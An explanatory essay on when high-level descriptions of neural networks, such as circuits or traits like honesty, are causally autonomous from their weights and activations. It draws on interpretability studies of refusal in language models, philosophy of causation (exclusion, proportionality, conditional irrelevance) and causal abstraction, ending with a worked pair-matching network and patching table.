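# When high-level descriptions of neural networks are causally autonomous from their underlying mechanisms

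## Levels of description and what autonomy means

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the program does its task well. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. People describe such systems by the numbers inside them, the procedure those numbers implement, regularities in the output, or aims and traits, as when someone calls a model cautious. Each of these is a level of description, meaning a choice of variables used to describe the system. A higher-level description is causally autonomous when, for stated outcomes and under stated conditions, it can be used to answer questions about effects and interventions correctly without more detail from lower levels.

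People who rely on a statement such as "the model is honest" expect it to hold for new questions and to remain true if the model changes. A record of honest replies cannot guarantee this, because those replies may have depended on details of the model that the word "honest" does not describe.

### One reply at four levels

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of the path from one question to its reply inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer. Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it replied "Basketball".

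At the lowest level, the reply is the result of arithmetic. The network turns each token of the question into a list of numbers, and successive layers multiply these lists by the weights and pass the results through simple nonlinear functions. The intermediate numbers, called activations, vary with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed. The last layer scores every possible next token, and the first token of the reply was "I", the start of "I apologize".

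One level up, the same reply is the output of an algorithm. Single neurons tend to contribute to many unrelated functions, so Lindsey and colleagues replaced part of the network with a substitute built from 30 million "features". These units are mostly inactive and often correspond to a concept a person can name. The researchers grouped related features by hand and traced the influence of one group on another. In the Batkin case, sport features favour naming a sport, but a group labelled "can't answer" favours an apology more strongly. Features that respond to any prompt in chat format activate "can't answer" by default, and features for unfamiliar names add to its activation. In the Jordan case, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppress "can't answer", and the model names the sport.

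A behavioural description leaves out the model's internals. For example, Haiku declines questions about people with unfamiliar names and answers questions about famous people. The highest level is an agent-level description, which uses beliefs, goals, values or character traits. Here, it attributes the reply to Haiku's honesty about the limits of its knowledge. This description applies much more broadly than the behavioural rule, since it would lead a user to expect the same honesty about obscure court cases or drug interactions.

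These levels resemble those of the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes from the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. A cash register, for example, does addition, but it may add in decimal or binary and may be built from gears or silicon. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies Marr's levels to neural networks. The paper's example is deception, with one question for each level: what would count as lying for an AI system, how a model represents the truth and the intention to depart from it, and which circuits are responsible.

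### Terms for relating the levels

A causal model, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it, is a set of variables with a function for each one that gives its value from the values of its causes. A drastic simplification of the Batkin circuit needs only three:

- K = 1 if the name belongs to a known entity, otherwise 0
- C = 1 − K, where C stands for "can't answer"
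- R = "decline" if C = 1, otherwise the name of a sport

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it. If the question is still about Michael Batkin but we force K to 1, C becomes 0 and the little model predicts that Haiku will name a sport. Lindsey and colleagues did this to the real network by raising the activity of the "known answer" features, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport (chess was among the answers). Swapping Batkin's name for Jordan's would also have changed K, but it would have changed everything else that depends on the name too, whereas the intervention leaves the question unchanged.

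Getting from activations to a variable like C requires a coarse-graining, which is a map that groups many lower-level states into one higher-level state. For example, a coarse-graining could set C = 1 for every pattern of activations in which the "can't answer" features are strongly active, and C = 0 for every other pattern. A realiser is a lower-level state that puts the system in a given higher-level state, so the exact activations behind the Batkin apology are a realiser of C = 1. Another realiser occurred when the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their own team. Haiku declined again, with the "can't answer" features active alongside activations for quite different words. Multiple realisation means that one higher-level state has many realisers.

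Higher-level facts about a network still supervene on lower-level ones, which means that the higher level cannot change without some change at the lower level. If Haiku had answered "tennis" instead of declining, some number in the computation, or in the random draw that picks each token, would have had to differ. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised*, treats supervenience as a sense in which lower-level facts are relevant, and one strong enough to make it puzzling that scientists can so often ignore them. Ecologists, for example, study wildebeest without consulting quantum mechanics, although wildebeest are made entirely of things that quantum mechanics describes. A solution can start from multiple realisation, which allows many lower-level differences to leave the higher level unchanged.

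### Why the weights are not an explanation

Geiger and colleagues open with a thought experiment in which scientists can record every neuron in a brain at any precision and alter its activity at will. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have answered that most of the work of explaining thought would still remain. Researchers who study neural networks are already close to having this kind of access. They have every weight, can compute the output for any input, and can intervene anywhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a strange paradox that this complete formal knowledge still does not amount to understanding the system.

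Anyone who has the weights can, in one sense, predict what the model will say by running it, but this only produces one reply at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens, so nobody can find out whether Haiku will ever invent a sport for a stranger by trying them all. A usable prediction has to cover prompts that nobody has run, which requires a shorter description that captures a regularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression in this way, saying that a person who understands a set of observations can reproduce them from something more concise. They add that compression alone is not enough; a zip file, for example, is compact, but a person can't understand its contents by reading it in a text editor.

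An explanation should also pick out what made the difference. The list of weights doesn't separate the weights that mattered from the many that could have been slightly different without turning the apology into "tennis". Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the variables that matter are generally not weights or neurons, so researchers have to posit them and test them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. This is hard even with full access to the network. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

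*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that no single level has a unique claim to be the mechanistic one, and that the most important level depends largely on what the researcher wants to do. A higher level is therefore not necessarily better. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers treat the level as a hypothesis, because people tend to assume that a phenomenon exists at whatever level their method returned something interesting. Their example comes from the prefrontal cortex, where task variables can still be read from the population of neurons after excluding every neuron that individually tracks them, so a search for single selective neurons would have missed this population-level information.

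### Predicting, intervening and explaining

A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm. In the version of this example that the philosopher James Woodward (2007) discusses, atmospheric pressure causes both the reading and the storm, and the reading has no effect on the weather. Someone can therefore use the barometer to decide whether to take a coat, but pushing the needle down by hand would not bring rain.

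Networks can also contain signals that, like a barometer, predict an outcome without controlling it. Researchers often look for a direction in a network's activations, which is a fixed list of numbers. They can detect something by measuring how far a given activation points along the direction, or steer the network by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation and watching how the output changes. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that separates invented entities from real ones without error, but steering along it barely changes whether the model declines to answer and, if anything, makes fabrication worse. The direction that does control refusals is a weak detector. The paper reports the same gap between detection and control in four models.

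Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far the best directions for detecting and for steering truthfulness and sentiment differ in three chat models. Let Δ be the difference between the average activations for two groups, such as true and false answers, and let Σ be a matrix describing how widely activations spread within each group. In the idealised case the best detector is Σ⁻¹Δ, which gives less weight to dimensions where the examples vary a lot for other reasons. Steering worked better with directions closer to Δ. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction did better just because it was applied more strongly. The best detector was not the best direction for steering in any of the six combinations of model and concept. This mismatch is milder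 than in the barometer case, where intervening on the detector has no effect at all.

Sometimes a direction that detects a property can also be used to control the model's behavior. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found such a direction for entity familiarity in Google's Gemma-4-12B. Steering the model one way along it raised the refusal rate on well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and steering it the other way lowered the rate on unknown entities from 73% to zero. Researchers have to test whether a predictive variable also gives control for each model and each direction.

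A feature that can be used to control a model's behavior may not explain that behavior. Geiger and colleagues adopt the view that explaining an outcome means identifying what made the difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened otherwise. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) examined a published feature of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model, that responds to unfamiliar entities. Strong steering with this feature raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. But when they set the feature to a value near the top of its range on ordinary prompts, the rate changed by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Setting a separate refusal direction to an ordinary value in the same way raised refusals by 29 points, so the method alone doesn't account for the weak result. The feature can make the model decline, but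 on this evidence it contributes little to the model's ordinary refusals.

Some of the same doubt applies to the Haiku circuit. Lindsey and colleagues needed intervention strengths quite high relative to the features' activity on the original prompts, and they concluded that they had only partly explained the behavior. Still, their algorithm explains a failure that the higher-level descriptions do not. When they asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Nobody would predict this from the description "honest about the limits of its knowledge." In the algorithm, a familiar name weakly activates the "known answer" features, which inhibit the default apology whether or not Haiku has a correct title to offer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

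### Autonomous for which outcome, and under which conditions

Robertson defines autonomy as a three-place relation in which an outcome is autonomous from some lower-level detail, given some higher-level fact. The question of whether the algorithmic description of Haiku is autonomous is therefore incomplete unless it specifies all three.

A claim of autonomy has to specify the outcome. The variable C may be enough to tell whether Haiku declines, but it does not determine the wording of the apology or explain why one forced guess was chess. The interventions matter as well, because a description can reliably predict the effect of one change but not of its apparent opposite. Forcing up "known answer" in the Batkin prompt produced a sport, as the three-variable model predicts. In the Jordan prompt, however, forcing up the "unknown name" features was not enough to produce a refusal, and suppressing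 "known answer" only sometimes led to words like "Underspecified".

High-level claims also depend on background conditions. Water boils at 100°C in a kitchen but at a lower temperature on Everest, and Robertson handles such exceptions by writing the conditions into the claim. For Haiku, one condition is the chat format. Without it, the model completed a sentence about Michael Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". Another condition is the choice of model. Brzezinka could separate real from invented entities in the activations of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, but Qwen confidently made up answers to questions about obscure Polish figures. An internal sign of unfamiliarity leads to a refusal only in a model that has a policy of refusing.

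Even within these limits, autonomy comes in degrees. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, relies heavily on conditional irrelevance, which means that changing the realisers makes no difference once the higher-level variables are fixed. Robertson allows this condition to hold only approximately, with some lower-level states as exceptions. How close the approximation must be depends on the use. She notes that Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough to send astronauts to the moon but not to run GPS.

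## How a higher-level cause can make lower-level detail irrelevant

### The exclusion argument

The activations behind Haiku's apology about Michael Batkin realised its "can't answer" state. Those activations and the weights were enough to produce the apology, so it is hard to see what the state itself contributed. Philosophers have long had the same worry about minds. When a monkey intends to reach for something, a pattern of neural firing realises the intention. If that firing is enough to move the arm, the intention seems to contribute nothing to the movement.

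The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into the exclusion argument. For levels of description in general, it has five premises:

1. A higher-level state is not identical to its realiser, since another realiser could have produced the same higher-level state.
2. Whenever the higher-level state obtains, some realiser is present and makes it obtain.
3. The realiser is sufficient for the effect.
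4. If one state is sufficient for an effect, no separate state at the same time also causes it, unless the effect is overdetermined. For example, two votes in favour overdetermine the passing of a measure that needed only one.
5. Higher-level states and their realisers do not overdetermine their effects, because they are not independent in the way that two voters are.

The conclusion is that the higher-level state does not cause the effect. Premise 3 is a hypothesis about physics when applied to a brain, but it is hardly in doubt for a neural network, since anyone with the weights can set the activations and compute what follows. If the argument is sound, "can't answer" is at best a convenient label for the activations that caused the effect.

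### Causes with the right amount of detail

Stephen Yablo's reply uses a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet was enough to make it peck, but it seems better to say that it pecked because the target was red. Yablo's reason is that a good cause is proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes just enough detail to bring the effect about. His test, which Woodward sets out, compares a candidate cause with more general and more specific ones. If the target had been red but not scarlet, the pigeon would still have pecked, so "scarlet" is too specific. If it had been coloured but not red, the pigeon would not have pecked, so "coloured" is too general. On this view, the neural firing is too specific, like scarlet, and the intention is proportional, like red.

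The philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) developed a similar reply by treating causes as difference-makers. On their account, a state causes an effect if, in the relevant situations, the effect occurs when the state is present and does not occur when it is absent. Suppose the monkey would still have reached if a slightly different firing pattern had realised the same intention. Then the intention made the difference, and the exact firing pattern did not. List and Menzies call the relation between the intention and the reach realisation-insensitive, because it survives small changes to the realiser. In these cases the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which is the reverse of Kim's exclusion. But if a small change in the firing would have stopped the reach while leaving the intention in place, the intention was not the cause. Researchers have to find out which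 is true case by case.

Woodward shares much of this view, but he does not think a higher-level cause makes the lower-level claim false. His minimal condition for causation is that at least one intervention on the cause, in the given circumstances, would change the effect. Changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pigeon from pecking, so scarlet did cause the peck. Saying so is less informative than saying that red caused it, because it leaves out that the pigeon would also have pecked at a maroon target.

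*Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of this literature, points to a larger gap. Even if the firing is not a difference-maker, it is still sufficient for the reach, so a defender of Kim can insist that a sufficient lower-level state makes the intention causally irrelevant. Someone who rejects that principle has to argue against it directly. Sufficiency is little help in predicting or changing a network, though, because a complete list of activations or weights does not show which ones made the difference.

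### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward's conditional irrelevance turns the idea of insensitivity into an exact condition. Let U stand for the higher-level variables, L for the lower-level variables and E for the outcome. L is irrelevant to E conditional on U when:

- some interventions on U change E;
- some interventions on L change E;
- while an intervention holds U at a fixed value, no further intervention on L that is consistent with that value changes E.

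If g is the coarse-graining that maps lower-level states to higher-level ones, any two lower-level states with g(l₁) = g(l₂) must lead to the same E. This is much stronger than multiple realisation, because every realiser of a higher-level state must lead to the same outcome. The requirement that L can change E excludes trivial cases. In Robertson's example, a spare football at home has no effect on the path of a football in the park, but this independence is too trivial to explain anything.

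Suppose a small network takes two shapes as input and outputs whether they match. Its middle layer produces an activation vector (a, b, c). The later layers output "same" if a > b and "different" otherwise, so c, which encodes the colour of the shapes, doesn't affect the output. We can define a higher-level variable S that is "same" if a > b and "different" otherwise. Many vectors realise the value "same", including (3, 1, 0), (9, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 7). Swapping one of these for another doesn't change the output, but replacing any of them with (1, 3, 0) changes it to "different". We can therefore predict the output from S alone, and control it by setting S, without knowing the values of a, b and c.

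This holds for only one outcome. If the network also gives a confidence that grows with a − b, then (9, 1, 0) produces a more confident "same" than (3, 1, 0), so the difference between them still matters once S is fixed. If the next question is about colour, c matters. Causal abstraction extends the requirement from single outcomes to whole causal models, whose interventions must match across levels.

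Woodward defines irrelevance by interventions rather than statistics, and the two can give different results. Suppose the later layers reverse the answer whenever c is above 100, and no ordinary pair of shapes produces such a value. In ordinary runs, S would predict the answer perfectly, and knowing the exact vector would not improve the prediction. But an intervention that set c to 101 while leaving S unchanged would flip the answer. For such cases, Woodward allows weaker conditions, such as irrelevance for almost all lower-level states or for the most likely ones. In this network, S makes the detail irrelevant for ordinary inputs, which is enough for someone who only gives the network such inputs, but not for someone who steers it by adding large vectors to its activations.

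Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, describes a biological case in which scientists set the higher-level variable directly. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modelled the electrical impulse of a nerve cell using the voltage across the whole membrane. They used a device called a voltage clamp to hold this voltage at a chosen level, whatever the ion channels in the membrane were doing, and the channels responded as the model predicted. The clamp does not fix the arrangement of individual charges along the membrane, so a repeatable response is evidence that this arrangement makes little difference to the channels. Finer detail does matter for some other outcomes. To explain how a neuron's branches behave, researchers need the cell's spatial structure, and some of their models divide the cell into as many as 1,000 compartments.

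### Total cholesterol, where the realiser matters

Total cholesterol is the standard example of a higher-level variable that does not make lower-level detail irrelevant. It is roughly the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* considers a finding that patients with a medium total are 20% less likely to develop heart disease. This finding does not establish how bringing a patient's total to a medium level would affect their risk, because a medium total could consist of high LDL and low HDL or medium amounts of both.

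Total cholesterol can fall while a patient's risk rises. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk score is LDL minus HDL. A patient with 120 units of LDL and 80 of HDL has a total of 200 and a risk score of 40. Another patient with 160 and 40 has the same total but a risk score of 120. If a treatment moved the first patient to 150 and 30, the total would fall to 180 and the risk score would triple to 120.

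"Set total cholesterol to x" is therefore an ambiguous intervention. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* notes that a doctor could carry it out in many ways, each setting LDL to some amount and HDL to the rest of the total. Nobody can predict the effect on the patient without knowing which one the doctor will use. The post adds that total cholesterol might be a good variable for another disease that depended only on the total.

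Most higher-level claims have exceptions. Robertson imagines a pigeon called Sophie that pecks at every red target except when the light reaching her eye has a wavelength of exactly 653 nanometres. The claim that red causes Sophie to peck is a good approximation, and excluding that wavelength makes it exact. Robertson argues that no background condition would rescue the claim about total cholesterol in this way, because that claim was never an approximation. A condition that fixed the ratio of LDL to HDL would give the total a single effect, but it would also bring back the detail that the total was supposed to leave out.

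Scores for the behaviour of language models can have the same fault. Suppose a developer measures a model's caution by adding its refusals of dangerous requests to its refusals of harmless ones. Training that raises the score by ten points could make the model safer if it refuses more dangerous requests, or less useful but no safer if it refuses more harmless ones. The developer therefore couldn't predict the effect of making the model "more cautious" without knowing which refusals would increase.

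### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that the special sciences (all sciences other than fundamental physics) are autonomous. Barry Loewer replied that Fodor used the word in two senses, neither of which gave him the kind of autonomy he wanted. In the first sense, autonomy means that ecologists can work without consulting quantum physicists. This is a fact about how people organise research, and it might only reflect how hard it is to solve the equations of physics for a wildebeest. In the second, autonomy means that the higher-level facts could have been different while all the physical facts stayed the same, which contradicts supervenience, a thesis Fodor accepted.

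Robertson's answer is that these are not the only options. She doesn't set out to defend Fodor, but she thinks there is a kind of autonomy that belongs to the world and is compatible with supervenience. She calls it generalised autonomy. Let A be the outcome, B a higher-level fact and b the lower-level fact that realises B. A is autonomous from b given B when two conditions hold:

- P(A | b) > P(A), so the lower-level fact matters on its own;
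- P(A | B and b) ≈ P(A | B), so it makes almost no further difference once B is given.

The speeds of the molecules in a kettle affect whether the water boils, but they make almost no further difference once the temperature is given. The higher-level cause does not have to guarantee its effect. For instance, a fact about a language model could give a refusal a probability of 70% and still satisfy the definition, if taking the exact activations into account left the probability at 70%.

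Robertson does not specify how B and A are connected, so she can treat several kinds of autonomy as one. The connection is causal when a red target makes the pigeon peck. It is law-based in the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whatever its individual molecules are doing. It is dynamical when B is an earlier state of the same system. For example, the centre of a kicked football follows Newton's equations, which have no variables for the ball's molecules. A process that can be predicted from its own past in this way has closure.

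Besides having exceptions, such as Sophie's wavelength, this kind of autonomy can be partial because one fact is autonomous while a closely related fact is not. Evolutionary biology can explain why European robins migrate without mentioning their quantum states, but explaining how they find their way requires quantum mechanics. Robertson therefore attributes autonomy to particular facts rather than whole theories.

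She uses generalised autonomy to answer the suspicion that higher-level sciences exist only because physics is too hard for us. Ecologists can ignore quantum mechanics because, given the biological facts, its details are irrelevant to the migration of wildebeest. Biologists do have to learn some physics where the details are relevant, as in the robin's navigation. Woodward supports the same conclusion by citing the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who wrote that if large-scale behaviour were sensitive to every small detail, engineers would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer. Engineers could not then use a simpler description, even if they wanted one.

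Robertson also differs from Fodor in allowing that an autonomous higher-level fact may be fully derivable from lower-level ones. Physicists can derive the gas law from the statistics of molecules, and the derivation shows which molecular details don't affect the law. Similarly, if researchers derived the "can't answer" circuit from Haiku's weights, the circuit would still be autonomous, and they would have a better idea of where its autonomy holds.

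### Explanations that are too specific or nearly empty

So far we have assumed that "red" is the obvious higher-level variable in the pigeon example. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality gives no reason to choose it. She criticizes an earlier version of Woodward's principle, which required different values of the cause to go with different values of the effect. A variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan, satisfies this principle as well as "red or not red" does, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. Yet the scarlet-or-cyan variable is far too specific.

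An obvious fix is to require the variable to cover every circumstance that would produce or prevent a peck. "Red or not red" then does better than "scarlet or cyan", since it also covers maroon, green and the rest. But if the pigeon would also peck when someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum, the most complete cause would be "a red target or food or tickling or stimulation". By the same standard, an ecologist should explain a fall in rabbit numbers by saying that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens, rather than by citing the increase in foxes alone. Franklin-Hall says that explanations this abstract suffer from "explanatory hypoxia".

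She then considers whether stability could favor "red" over the long disjunction. A causal relation is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. The disjunction depends on more of them than "red" does, because each route to a peck has its own requirements, such as enough light to see the target. But one can write these requirements into the variable, as in "a red target in good light, or food with enough air to carry the smell", and so on. The resulting explanation is as stable as a law of physics, but it amounts to saying that the pigeon was in one of the circumstances in which it pecks. Franklin-Hall compares this with the explanation mocked by Molière, that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The equivalent for a network would be that Haiku declined because it was in one of the states in which it declines, which covers every refusal but would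 not help anyone change one.

Woodward accepts that his earlier principle was inadequate. Under his revised version, we compare the true causal claims that people can formulate and prefer those that represent more fully how the outcome depends on its causes. "Scarlet or cyan" is a worse claim because it leaves out most colours. The long disjunction is worse because it merges variables that can change separately. An experimenter can change the colour of the target without tickling the pigeon, and a blindfold stops the colour from having any effect while tickling still works. To represent these facts, a model needs separate variables for colour and tickling rather than a single variable for "any of the above". Scarlet and maroon can safely be grouped together, since a target cannot be both at once.

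Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the interventions that each explanation identifies. One can infer from "the pigeon pecked because the target was red" that changing the target to cyan would have prevented the peck. The scarlet-or-cyan explanation provides only that information, while "red" covers the other colours as well. The disjunction does not improve on "red" in the same way. It implies that removing the red target, the food and the tickling together would have prevented the peck, but not that changing the colour alone would have, because it leaves open whether someone was also tickling the pigeon. A person can therefore prefer "red" to "scarlet" without having to prefer the disjunction to "red".

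These replies answer the charge that proportionality leads inevitably to empty explanations, but they depend on being able to tell separate variables from different values of one variable. Woodward's test is whether every combination of their values is logically possible, but he does not offer a general account of when to merge variables. The answer is easy for the pigeon, but finding it for a network may take experiments. A model might refuse because it does not recognise a name or because a request is dangerous, and a researcher can't assume that a single "refusal" variable covers both. If suppressing one cause leaves the other working, the description needs two variables, as it does for the blindfolded pigeon.

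### What remains disputed

Philosophers still disagree about whether a higher-level explanation is ever better than a complete lower-level one, or only as good. On Woodward's revised principle, a variable that distinguishes every shade of colour, together with a list of the shades that make the pigeon peck, does exactly as well as "red", because it represents the same dependence in more words. He concludes that conditional irrelevance permits the use of the higher-level variable without making it superior. Blanchard is not convinced that the two are equal and is inclined to keep the preference for "red" because it describes the dependence more concisely. For Robertson, adding truly irrelevant details would not improve an explanation.

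Woodward can make a modest claim because only the higher-level explanation is available in his usual examples. He compares only explanations that someone can produce, and nobody can produce an explanation of the stock market from particle physics. With a neural network, anyone who has the weights can write out every step from a prompt to a reply. Woodward counts a derivation as produced even if no human can follow it, so the lower-level explanation of a single reply is available. A higher-level description such as "can't answer" therefore has to be justified by evidence that the remaining detail makes no difference, and by the need to cover prompts that nobody has run.

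There is also no agreed way to stop explanations without a suspicious "or" from becoming too general. "Socrates died because he drank poison" is more general than "Socrates died because he drank hemlock", but *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that the hemlock explanation seems at least as good. Some philosophers would balance generality against naturalness, the degree to which a category matches real divisions in the world. Blanchard objects that it is unclear how anyone could find out which categories are natural. Franklin-Hall also discusses John Campbell's suggestion to choose the variables that people can presently control. This favours psychology over neuroscience for explaining human behaviour, because we can talk to people more easily than we can adjust their neurons. It gives much less guidance for a neural network, because a researcher can change an activation about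 as easily as a prompt.

Woodward thinks it plausible that facts about the brain affect many kinds of behaviour even when the psychological facts are held fixed. Autonomy is then only partial, and he says the best explanation combines variables from both levels. Haiku's invented answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers seems to need the same kind of explanation, since anyone who describes Haiku as honest has to add facts about its circuit to predict that mistake.

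## Matching interventions across levels with causal abstraction

Conditional irrelevance deals with one outcome at a time. The claim that a network runs a particular algorithm is broader, because it covers what would happen if a researcher changed any of the algorithm's steps. In the three-variable model of Haiku, for instance, forcing "can't answer" back on after forcing "known entity" to 1 should restore the apology. Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models that covers all such changes together. It holds when intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening.

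### Two routes to the same result

Let L be the low-level model, such as a network with one variable per activation, and let H be the high-level model, such as an algorithm. Two maps connect them. The coarse-graining τ turns each complete state of L into a state of H, and ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. If Run(L, i) is the state that L ends up in under the intervention i, the condition is:

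τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i.

On the left, we run the low-level model under the intervention and then translate the resulting state. On the right, we translate the intervention and then run the high-level model. This is called the commuting condition because a diagram commutes when two routes through it always agree. When it holds, running the high-level model alone gives the same answers about allowed interventions as running the low-level model and translating the result.

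Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) introduced this condition as "exact transformation" in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Their models include random outside influences, so they compare probability distributions instead of single states. In one of their examples, a physicist could work out how heating a gas changes the motion of every molecule and then calculate the temperature and pressure, or could reason about temperature and pressure directly. They also require ω to preserve the order of interventions. If one intervention does everything another does and also sets further variables, its translation must include the other's translation. This lets someone reason at the high level about removing one light bulb from a room and then another.

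We can use the condition to decide when it is safe to combine variables. Suppose that n low-level causes X₁ to Xₙ have linear effects on m outcomes Y₁ to Yₘ. The average of the causes is a legitimate high-level variable for the average outcome if raising any cause by one unit adds the same total amount, a, to the outcomes. The average outcome is then (a·n/m) times the average cause, plus outside influences, regardless of which causes were raised. Total cholesterol breaks this rule because LDL and HDL affect the risk of heart disease in opposite directions.

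### Closing the loopholes

Exact transformation leaves the modeller free to choose the probabilities, the allowed interventions and both maps. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that this freedom lets unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other. For example, if no interventions are allowed on either model and each is certain to be in one particular state, a coarse-graining that sends every state of one model to the actual state of the other satisfies the condition, in either direction. They therefore require the match to hold for every probability distribution over the outside influences.

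Another of their examples depends on the choice of ω. In one model, X₂ copies X₁. In the other, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Suppose the modeller allows only interventions that set X₁ in the copying model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the independent model. The two models then respond identically, and each counts as an exact transformation of the other, although only one of them contains a causal link. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes the same weakness more generally: the fewer interventions the modeller allows, the less the high-level model is related to the low-level one.

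Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention fixes some variables and leaves others open. We use τ to translate every low-level state that is still possible into a high-level state. If the resulting set consists of exactly those high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, ω maps the intervention to setting those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no high-level counterpart. In their election example, the low-level model has 99 voters and the high-level model has only the vote totals of three groups of 33. Making one person vote yes leaves that group's total anywhere from 1 to 33, so this intervention has no high-level counterpart. Fixing all 33 votes in a group sets its total. They also require τ to reach every high-level state, so a modeller cannot add high-level states that no low-level state maps to.

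The strictest relation in their paper is constructive abstraction. Each high-level variable gets its own group of low-level variables, no two groups overlap, and the high-level model ignores the rest. The vote totals satisfy this, but kinetic and potential energy do not, because the formulas ½mv² and 9.81mh both contain the mass, which would have to belong to two groups. Energy is still a reasonable high-level description if people set mass, speed and height together, but changing the mass alone has no fixed translation into a high-level intervention. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under some minor technical conditions, every abstraction that supports all high-level interventions is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that are not constructive.

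*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied constructive abstraction to neural networks. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) turned it into a general framework for interpretability research. They show that a constructive abstraction can be built from three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable, as when "red" replaces "scarlet" and "maroon".

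Exact transformation allows any pair of maps that preserves the order of interventions, as long as the two levels agree on the effects of the allowed interventions. Constructive abstraction also requires each neuron to belong to at most one high-level variable.

### A network that compares pairs

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues illustrate constructive abstraction with hierarchical equality, a task psychologists have used to test abstract reasoning in children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. For example, the answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but no for (A, B, C, C).

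The obvious algorithm uses three XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. With inputs A₁ to A₄, which are each 0 or 1, the circuit is:

- B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂), which records whether the first pair matches
- B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄), which records whether the second pair matches
- C = XNOR(B₁, B₂), which is the answer

The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Its nonlinear function is ReLU(n), which equals n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. The units in the first hidden layer are:

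- H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Let p = H₁ + H₂ and q = H₃ + H₄. These are the sizes of the differences within the two pairs. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the last layer combines them with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

The network's answer is yes if Y is 0 and no if Y is positive. The last two weights must be negative. With +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give an output of 1.98, and the answer would wrongly be no. The formula for the larger version of this network in *Causal Abstraction* subtracts the same terms.

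To relate the two models, we match B₁ with the group {H₁, H₂} and B₂ with {H₃, H₄}. The coarse-graining sets B₁ to 1 if H₁ and H₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise. It sets B₂ from H₃ and H₄ in the same way and ignores the second hidden layer. We then run the network on a base input and on a source input. Finally, we run it on the base again, but overwrite H₁ and H₂ with their values from the source run. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

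| Run | Inputs | H₁, H₂ | H₃, H₄ | Y | Network | B₁, B₂ | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |
| Source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | no |
| Base with the source's H₁, H₂ | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |
| Source with the base's H₁, H₂ | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0 | yes |

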